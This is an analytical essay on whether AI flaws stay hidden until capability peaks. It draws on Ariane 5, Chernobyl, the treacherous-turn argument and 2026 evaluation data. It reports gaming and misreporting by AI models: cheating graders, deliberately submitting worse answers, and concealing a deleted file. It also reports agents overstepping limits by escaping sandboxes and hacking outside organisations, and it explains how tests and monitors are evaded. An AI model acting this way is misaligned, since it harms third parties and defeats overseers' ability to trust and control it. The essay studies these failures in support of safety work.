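The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded on its first flight, on June 4, 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software that engineers had carried over from the Ariane 4 rocket. The code converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which can't hold a value above 32,767. The number stayed below that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

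The unit that measured the rocket's motion then shut itself down, as its specification required after any software error. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier. The main computer treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. Until about a second before the failure, the rocket had behaved normally.

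The faulty code aligned the unit before launch and was no longer useful when it failed. Ariane 4 kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight so that crews could restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they had done once, in 1989. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For horizontal velocity, this was true only of Ariane 4.

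Ariane 5 is a good example of a trigger, because an old flaw had no effect until performance passed a definite level. But it does not illustrate failure near a peak well, because the rocket was less than four kilometres up and still had to gain nearly all the speed it needed for orbit. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the flaw, but the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

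Yudkowsky expects AI to have triggers of this kind because a more intelligent system has more options. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers. If a model is too weak to do that, no one can observe whether it would. In the MIRI essay, he supports the idea with the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for tens of thousands of years human behaviour served that end fairly well. Then technology advanced very quickly, and people invented contraception. This is a single case, and natural selection differs from neural network training in many ways.

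He also suggests that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after systems become able to deceive their developers. This is a guess about the order of problems that nobody has yet seen, and it assumes, for lack of better information, that deception appears about midway through them.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that the evidence contradicts the idea that misalignment necessarily becomes intractable past some threshold. It points out that AI has improved along smooth, predictable curves across more than six orders of magnitude. This counts against the view that such a threshold is inevitable, but it can't rule out a threshold further along. Ariane 5's velocity also rose smoothly until the number was too large for the rocket's software to handle.

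If reaching a certain capability level triggers a hidden weakness, systems at that level should fail in ways that weaker systems don't under the same test. The prediction is wrong if weaker systems already have the problem, or if systems exceed the stated level without developing it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures beforehand. The Ariane 5 failure partly supports his view, because a ground test would have been enough to reveal the fault. But the rocket's engineers knew the trajectory it would fly, and nobody knows the equivalent conditions for a superintelligence.

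### Concealment and the treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that an AI could conceal its flaws in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* begins with years in which AI causes fewer accidents as it improves, and people conclude that smarter systems are safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in a sandbox, where its behavior improves as its intelligence grows. They let it out and it turns against them, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

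He assumes that the AI has aims its developers would correct if they knew about them, and that the AI understands this. While it is weak, open resistance would fail and might lead the developers to shut it down, so cooperation serves its aims until it is strong enough to win. It could then stop cooperating without any change in its aims.

Good behaviour is then weak evidence of good aims. Suppose inspectors think a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and an aligned model would always pass their test. If a misaligned model would fail half the time, a pass reduces the chance to about 5%. But the chance stays at 10% if a misaligned model can recognize the test and always passes, however many times the inspectors repeat it.

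*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses Volkswagen's diesel engines to illustrate how an AI might behave under monitoring. Volkswagen programmed the engines to reduce emissions only during tests. The case shows that a system can pass a test repeatedly without having the property the test is supposed to measure. It is not evidence that an AI would develop such a strategy by itself, because Volkswagen's engineers did the deceiving.

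Training may make concealment more likely. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that penalizing a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. More capable systems are better at predicting what people will notice. Developers could see fewer lies in each new model and think that the problem was going away or that earlier models had not been intelligent enough.

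The turn comes when the AI expects to succeed. This depends on human defences as well as the AI's own ability, and may happen far from any peak. The turn may also come early if the AI is likely to be replaced soon. For example, a system might have a 20% chance of success now and an 80% chance next year, but only a 10% chance of still being in use by then. Waiting gives it an 8% chance overall, so it does better by acting now. Replacing models frequently could therefore lead to clumsy early attempts, which would at least provide a warning. Carlsmith notes that such warnings help less if highly capable systems follow soon afterwards.

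Bostrom also describes a turn that begins without deceit. An AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by being helpful. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The goal was badly chosen from the start, and the AI's new ability to exploit it is the trigger. The AI may then conceal its plan until nobody can stop it.

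The concealment version of the claim predicts that a system will behave well under observation and worse when it believes it can get away with it. Almost any result can be made to fit this prediction. Bostrom suggests that an AI might even malfunction on purpose, in a way that reassures engineers about its successor. The claim becomes testable only if its proponents say beforehand what evidence would change their minds. Reasonable evidence against it would be a series of capable models that behaved the same way when they had every reason to think nobody was watching, especially if examination of their internal workings also found no hidden aims.

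### Heavier use

Some flaws are rare. If one request in a million causes a dangerous answer, 10,000 test requests have about a 1% chance of including one. Ten million requests from the public will almost certainly include several. The public finds the flaw because it has used the model a thousand times as much as the testers did, and the model itself may not have changed.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that people often discover a system's unexpected behaviour only after its release. In one case, a system consistently gave instructions for building bombs if the user asked in Morse code. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) also reports that users find new ways for models to fail long after release.

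*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that even a superintelligent system could permanently have weaknesses that normal use rarely or never triggers. An opponent who knew about one could use it to make the system choose badly. The paper adds that some of these weaknesses might help people contain the system.

If heavy use is the explanation, discoveries should increase with the number and variety of requests, and people should find more flaws in a weak model with a billion users than in a powerful one with a few hundred. The simplest check is to give an older model the input that caused the newer one to fail. If the older model also fails, the flaw already existed and nobody had found it. If it handles the input correctly, the flaw is new or depends on greater capability. If it can't interpret the request at all, as a weak model might not be able to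 read Morse code, greater capability has exposed a gap in the newer model's training and is closer to a trigger for the flaw.

### Failures far from the peak

The Chernobyl reactor was least stable at low power. In April 1986 its operators planned to run a test at a thermal power of 700 megawatts. Power dropped unexpectedly, and when they couldn't restore it to that level, they went ahead at 200 megawatts, about 6% of full power. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), no rule prohibited operation below 700 megawatts, although there should have been one.

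The cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons that sustained the chain reaction, so when more water boiled, the reaction could speed up. In normal operation, other effects outweighed this, and a rise in power tended to correct itself. On the night of the test, with nearly all the control rods withdrawn, a rise in power caused a further rise. The reactor was also harder to control at low power, because below 10% of full power the control system relied on detectors outside the core, which couldn't show how power was distributed inside it.

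The emergency rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. When fully raised rods began to descend, the graphite displaced water at the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction. The IAEA isn't certain what started the final surge, but considers this effect probably decisive.

An accident at Leningrad in 1975 had already pointed to weaknesses in this type of reactor, and engineers at the Ignalina plant discovered the problem with the rods in 1983. The chief design engineer told other plants and promised changes, but didn't make them. People apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

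Chernobyl is therefore strong evidence against any general law that weaknesses appear near maximum performance. At both Chernobyl and Ariane 5, people took a system into conditions whose effects they had not properly analysed. Two accidents can't establish a rule, but unfamiliar conditions seem a more promising explanation of both than high performance.

Reliability engineering also gives reasons to expect failures early. Its "bathtub curve" shows a product's failure rate starting high, falling to a long flat stretch, and rising again as parts wear out. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 devices, 50 have a manufacturing defect. Half of the remaining defective devices fail each month, while sound ones fail at a rate of one in 1,000. About 26 devices fail in the first month and fewer than two in the sixth, because most of the defective devices have already failed and not because any individual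 device has become more reliable.

Software doesn't wear out, so the final rise doesn't apply to it directly. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that software "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system". But new software contains mistakes that its makers gradually find and fix, and every major change can introduce more.

The most capable AI model is usually also one of the newest, so people have had less time to find its flaws. A cluster of failures soon after its release might be due to its newness rather than its capability, which could make the hidden-weakness claim look true of AI when it isn't. To separate the two, researchers could compare models of different ability after similar amounts of use, or see whether failures decline as a model ages while its capability stays the same.

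### Whether the claim is true by definition

The main objection to the hidden-weakness claim is that people can identify a peak only afterwards, often because a failure ended the rise. Suppose that 1,000 projects each try to climb through ten levels of capability, with a 10% chance of a fatal failure at every level. About 650 projects fail, more than twice as many at the first level as at the tenth. Each of them fails at the highest level it reached, even though higher capability doesn't make failure more likely.

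When a failure stops progress, it also determines where the peak is. A study of only these failures would find that all of them happened at the peak, but this wouldn't be evidence for the claim. Failures that don't stop progress are easy to dismiss as early difficulties and leave out. If nothing serious has gone wrong yet, a defender of the claim can say that the peak is still to come. Stated this way, the claim can't be proved wrong, and it doesn't help inspectors decide when to look for weaknesses.

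Chernobyl shows how easily this can happen. The operators brought the reactor into a dangerous state at low power. The failure itself was a surge in power that destroyed the reactor, so a graph of its output would put the disaster at the peak.

The best reply is to replace the peak with a measured level of capability chosen in advance. For example, a proponent might predict that no model scoring below 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index will tamper with its own monitoring in more than one in 1,000 runs of a particular test, and that every model above 190 will do so in more than one in 100. These numbers are only illustrative. A model below 180 that tampered more often than predicted would refute the prediction, as would a model above 190 that tampered less often.

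Ariane 5's engineers could have made such a prediction exactly, because the conversion would fail if the number exceeded 32,767, whatever speed the rocket eventually reached. The inquiry board thought declaring such limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

The limit is harder to find in AI because nobody can read it from the code, and overall capability may be the wrong thing to measure. Engine size would have been a poor guide to Ariane 5's fault, which depended on horizontal velocity. Tests can also underestimate a system's abilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that they can't establish an upper bound, and gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of one common kind of software vulnerability in a benchmark. A model might therefore pass a threshold before anyone noticed. It might also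 score low deliberately to conceal its abilities.

A threshold set with a wide margin can allow for some of this error. The claim that remains after the reply is useful, but it is no longer specifically about the peak. A system might reach the dangerous level early in its development, or developers might never build a system that reaches it.

### What each version means for control

If greater reach is the main problem, limiting what a model may do matters at least as much as inspecting the model. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for a task, and considering every action that each new tool would make possible. Developers can extend those permissions gradually, as long as they track total damage as well as the failure rate.

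When a weakness appears only under particular conditions, a system needs to be tested under the conditions it is about to meet, because its predecessor's good record may be irrelevant. After the accident, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended adding flight-path data to the test requirements and checking every assumption about the range of values in the software. For AI, this would mean raising capability and access in small steps, with the authority to stop between them, though small steps help only if a problem can be detected before it becomes catastrophic.

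Early control is most urgent when a model conceals its weaknesses. Ordinary tests of behaviour may then give little warning, and restrictions have to work even if the model is trying to get around them. They also have to be in place before the model can defeat them, and developers can't judge when that will be from its apparent ability alone.

Some flaws appear only under heavy use, which is a reason to release models more slowly. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes releasing models to limited groups of users as an important way to learn what the models can do and where they fail. This works if early failures are small and the developer can withdraw or repair the model, but not if the first failure is irreversible or others already have copies.

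These measures can conflict. A gradual public release would reveal rare flaws, but it would also give a model that was concealing its aims more opportunities to act on them. Keeping the model inside the company would reduce those opportunities but leave many rare flaws undiscovered. A developer who doesn't know which kind of flaw to expect would do better to restrict the model's access first, then widen its use slowly enough that the model can still be withdrawn.

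## Whether the flaws of AI models grow or shrink as models improve

Whether AI models' flaws grow or shrink as the models improve depends on the kind of flaw, and on whether we count failures or measure the harm they cause. Researchers have now run enough experiments to test each version of the hidden-weakness claim separately. In the newest models, simple mistakes and cheating have mostly become rarer, but a single failure can do more damage than before. A few studies have also found flaws that appear suddenly in larger models or grow stronger during training.

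### Sudden changes in larger models

The best early evidence for a trigger comes from small, specialized agents. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on a task by exploiting how it is graded instead of doing it as intended. They trained agents in simulations of road traffic, the response to COVID-19, and insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and in an Atari game. They trained each agent on one of nine imperfect substitutes for the true reward. They then made the agents' neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger and compared the substitute score with the true one.

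In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse by the true measure, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway, and its reward was the average speed of traffic instead of the average journey time. Small agents let the cars merge, but agents above a certain size stopped them on the ramp, because traffic on the highway moves faster when it doesn't have to make room for them. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the cars on the ramp never reached their destinations.

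This fits the trigger version closely. The flaw was in the reward from the beginning, and the substitute score, which a developer would have watched, kept improving while the behaviour got worse. In the other four cases, the agents' growing ability did not make their behaviour worse. In the Atari game, larger agents flew better and scored higher by both measures. A flawed reward can therefore stay harmless, and nobody could have told from the substitute score alone which of the nine would go wrong.

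Researchers have disagreed about whether language models also change suddenly or only appear to because of how they are measured. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected abilities, such as some kinds of arithmetic, that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) argued in response that many of the jumps came from the scoring. A steady rise in skill can produce a sudden rise in score. For example, if a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 0.1%, while one that is right 80% of the time scores 11%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 60%.

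Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that some jumps in performance remain even with smoother measures. On certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold. Schaeffer's explanation is probably right for many of the original examples, but not all.

The dispute matters less for hidden weaknesses than it seems to. If a harmful act takes ten steps and fails unless every step works, the harm will jump just as the score does, even if the skill improves smoothly. The dispute still matters in practice because people can measure a smoothly improving skill before the jump.

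### Simple mistakes

The same arithmetic works against a model that has to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked each question six times, then estimated how often a model would give sixteen correct answers in a row, four for each variant in a family.

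The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but they averaged only 86% when they had to be right sixteen times. The weakest model fell from 69% to 19%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

Stronger models were generally more reliable, which counts against the idea that flaws of this kind grow with capability. But the relationship is loose. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, was less reliable than the cheaper Gemini 4 Neon. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable scored 74% on the stricter measure and Astra scored 92%. Refusals explain little of this gap, since Fable would still have scored only 77% if Kelly and colleagues had counted every refusal and technical failure as correct.

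The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these percentages don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. One person working alone answered about 91% of the original questions correctly, so the best models now make fewer of these mistakes than a typical person does.

A model can be unreliable because it gives the same wrong answer every time or because its answers vary from one try to the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, each problem accounted for roughly half of the shortfall. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study with Anthropic, examines how this balance changes as models improve. It splits error into bias, which is the same on every try, and variance, which changes between tries, so that error = bias² + variance. It measures incoherence as variance divided by total error. For example, a small model with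 a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4 would have an incoherence of 40%. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 would have a much lower total error, 3 instead of 10, but an incoherence of 67%.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to most questions from Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and Qwen3, a family of open models. The tasks included science questions, programming and safety questionnaires. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the less coherent its errors were. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

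If this continued, the failures of very capable AI would look more like industrial accidents than like an AI carrying out a plan. That would be evidence against the treacherous turn, which requires an AI to pursue the same hidden aim for a long time. But the largest Qwen3 model in the study has only 32 billion parameters, and the other models date from 2025. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks whose goals were correct. They worry that if the training goal is wrong, consistent pursuit of that goal will account for most of the error as models improve. Reward hacking is such a case, so their main result is weak evidence about it.

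### Cheating

In a 2025 experiment, a more capable model cheated more often than an earlier one. Palisade Research had models play chess against a program they couldn't beat and told them to win. According to the final figures in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026), OpenAI's o1-preview attempted to hack the game in 36% of its 123 runs, and the later o3 hacked it in 88%.

By the summer of 2026, the pattern was less clear. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, tested whether models broke the rules of computer-security exercises to find a hidden answer. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs, with 475 runs for each model. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.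 Yet METR, using different tasks, found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested, according to Forkast.

Some of the apparent change over time may also come from closer checking. Earlier audits of a security benchmark called Cybench had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked 1,518 runs by 22 models one by one and found cheating in 37.1% of passes under ordinary instructions. Models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest warning cut cheating overall from 33.0% to 8.5%, but it made four models cheat more, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own computers.

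The most recent results are more encouraging. In December, the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own tests of many models. The reward-hacking part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

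The table sets the results for seven models beside their scores from *Humanity's First Exam*.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Right on one try | Right sixteen times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 92.5% | 68.9% |
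| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 87.1% | 56.8% |

The model that cheated least was also the most reliable, and the one that cheated most was the least reliable, but the two flaws were less closely related among the models in between. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, was more reliable than either Claude model but cheated about twice as often. Who trained a model seems to matter at least as much as how capable it is, since OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests, which was that training techniques shape cheating, "not just raw capability".

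Comparisons within one company are more informative. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Google's Gemini 4 models all cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

This is strong evidence against a general rule that better models cheat more, but weaker evidence that cheating is going away. Gray Swan tests released models, and companies have a reason to hold back models that do badly on their own tests. The benchmark measures how often models cheat, but not how much harm they do. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself. Finally, a model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would at work.

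### Learning to please the grader

The last possibility is the hardest to rule out, because a model that aims to do the job and a model that aims for a high grade will usually act alike. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They used versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

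The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. The first copy learned that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The second learned the reverse. Both copies then received a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy would keep the promise more often than the second if the model followed its developers, and less often if it followed the grader.

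The version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For the early version the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The models also came to side more with the grader on questions of programming style where neither choice was better. When the experiment set other authorities against each other, without the grader, the results changed much less during training.

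As the model improved, its honesty came to depend much more heavily on what it thought would score well. Someone who only counted how often it mentioned graders could easily have missed this flaw. On tests that the researchers designed to bring out this behaviour, both versions mentioned graders in about 30% to 32% of their written reasoning.

Released models may not be as bad, because OpenAI trained these versions without its usual safety methods, and o3 is now an old model. A model that has learned to please graders might also simply become unpredictable when nobody is grading it, rather than follow a secret plan. Still, the experiment weakens the most natural reading of Gray Swan's results, because a model that has learned to please graders should do well on a test of cheating.

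There is also some direct evidence of concealment. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from the Claude Mythos system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. A model gained access to answers it wasn't supposed to see, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Other attempts have been clumsier. Forkast describes an Apollo Research test of whether GPT-5.6 Sol would underperform on purpose. In about 70% of the samples where the model tried to game the test, it was completely wrong about what the test was measuring.

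Asking models whether they tried to cheat is not a reliable check. AISI found that they didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have been hiding it, but AISI thinks others may have misunderstood the rules.

### Cheating that spreads

A model can also pass a test when it runs alone but fail when it runs alongside other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. They were instructed not to write code just to get past it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

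Agents running a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' work. If the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record copied it.

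Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%.

The agents' weights never changed, so the cheating came from what they had read. The cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. There, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, most of that difference disappeared. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

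These results support the idea of a trigger, but the trigger was a teammate's example and had little to do with capability. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for the old GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often one would arise in ordinary work.

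### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that were cheating on a test attacked organizations outside the laboratory. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security skills, in a sandbox that should have been offline. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents left the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI confirmed its involvement on July 21. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports that the models also broke into four other organizations.

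METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days. This is hard to reconcile with the view that advanced AI is a hot mess, because a large group of agents pursued the wrong goal, a high score, for long enough to do real harm. Hägele and colleagues had named a badly specified goal as the exception to their findings.

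OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". SecurityBuzz's *AI Models Keep Breaking Their Own Rules* disputes this because OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier that one of the two models involved had already escaped a sandbox in a similar way, though without hacking another company. In its technical report, OpenAI promised to improve alignment, training, supervision, infrastructure and incident response. Mowshowitz welcomed these steps in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) but thought the report showed little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture.

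The news led Anthropic to review its own tests. Digital Trends reported that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three companies, and by September 9 Anthropic had disclosed four incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that month, explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Despite the configuration mistake, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal the behaviour.

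AISI had trouble with its own tests too. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked "real people and organizations" while the institute was testing them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute hadn't told the models to stay off the internet and wasn't sure when, if ever, they understood their actions were real. Anthropic responded that the case showed the need for broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* presents the case as part of a growing problem of control.

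Meta and Google had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and in September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

### A flaw in the model or a failure of security

Some people mainly blame the companies' security. A model in a working sandbox can't attack anyone, and the companies were testing hacking, so they had every reason to expect it. Ward argues that at each stage a person could switch off the safeguard. Anthropic's configuration mistake and AISI's missing instruction support this view, which also explains why several unrelated companies had the same trouble within a few months, since they were running similar tests on models that had recently become good enough to get out.

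Others see a flaw in the models, since a skilled human tester who noticed that a practice target was a real company would normally stop. Better instructions alone would probably not have been enough to stop the models, because in Kouremetis's study some models kept cheating after explicit threats of failure. The situation also doesn't fully determine what a model does. When Vaid gave different models the same faulty test, Claude Opus 5.5 reported it while others cheated.

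Both explanations are partly correct, because the harm required both a security gap and a model that would exploit it. Better security would have prevented all of these incidents, but it can't help when a company deliberately gives an agent access to the internet, as customers increasingly want. For that kind of work, the flaw in the model matters more. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to accept this, since neither has treated its case as purely a security failure.

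The incidents also show that some flaws become visible early. Yudkowsky's example of a dangerous system included getting onto the internet without permission. Models have now done that part, and the damage was limited enough for people to investigate it afterwards. Models had shown a tendency to cheat even earlier. When o3 hacked a chess game in 2025, the worst result was a meaningless win. The models of 2026 had a similar tendency but were much more skilled.

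### Which versions gain support

A model with fewer flaws can still pose more risk if it has greater reach. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model was the best-aligned it had released and also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice would because the guide takes them to harder places. By Gray Swan's figures, Opus 5.5 cheats less often than Opus 5, but it would cheat more times in total if people gave it more than about 3.4 times as many tasks of the same kind.

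There is some evidence for the trigger version, mostly in a weaker form. Pan and colleagues found flaws that appeared above a certain level of capability, but in small agents with simple rewards. In language models, the clearest triggers so far have been circumstances, such as a teammate's cheating being accepted or an unexpected connection to the internet. A weaker model might react to the same circumstances but do less harm. Inspectors can recreate such circumstances in a test, which makes these flaws easier to check for than flaws triggered by a capability that doesn't exist yet.

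The evidence on whether models conceal their flaws is mixed. Models have hidden cheating and tried to game tests, and o3 relied more on its beliefs about the grader as training went on. But nobody has shown a model behaving well for months to pursue its own aim later, and Anthropic found no concealment in its four incidents. The newest models' low cheating rates can't settle the question, because a model that hid its flaws well would produce the same rates.

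Heavier use almost certainly reveals more flaws, but the data are poor. Kelly and colleagues began their benchmark with elementary mistakes that users had posted on social media. In one of their question families, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The other three variants caused few errors, so a tester who tried only one of those would probably have missed the flaw. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and classes 121 of them as severe. Without knowing how many tasks the agents performed, we can't tell whether they are getting worse or people are using them more.

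The claim is weakest in its strict form, that flaws stay invisible until a system is near its peak. Cheating was plain in models that are now obsolete, and the models with the highest scores in late 2026 are among those that cheat least. This record better fits a view that Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that small-scale cheating can be a warning of worse behaviour when more is at stake. The warning is useful only if the flaw shows up in small tasks, and Højmark's experiment is a reason to doubt that it always will.

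## What inspection before deployment can and cannot show

Before releasing a model, a company can test what the model can do, observe how it behaves when given an opportunity to misbehave, examine its internal workings, and let outsiders check the results. The company can combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use. How much these checks reveal depends on why a weakness is hidden, since a test that finds rare mistakes may be useless against a model that conceals its aims.

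### Tests of dangerous abilities

A test of dangerous abilities starts from a particular harm, such as the loss of human control over AI research. Testers break that harm down into tasks they can grade, give the model tools and instructions, and run it several times on each task. They compare the results with what skilled people can do, or with a capability threshold. The threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the company must have stated safeguards in place.

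METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in this way in June, using 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR wanted a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the tests did not provide one because Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. A little extra information from Anthropic suggested that the model was roughly in line with the trend.

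Success on a task shows that a model has the ability, but failure is harder to interpret because the testers may have given the model poor tools. OpenAI writes in its guidance on outside evaluations that claims about capability "are only as strong as the elicitation behind them", where elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give. For example, the choice of scaffold materially affected GPT-5.5's performance at simulated hacking.

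Cheating also complicates the score. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the software tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Counting a cheat as a success exaggerates the model's skill at the intended task, but counting it as a failure may understate that skill, because the model might have completed the task honestly.

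Ability tests are most useful against the greater-reach version of the hidden-weakness claim. They show how much damage a failure could do, and therefore how much access is reasonable, but not how often a model will fail. They can also give early signs of a trigger if the skill that sets it off improves gradually and someone is measuring it. They stop doing so once models get nearly everything right, as models had by August on Anthropic's most concrete tests of automated research.

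### Tests of behaviour and aims

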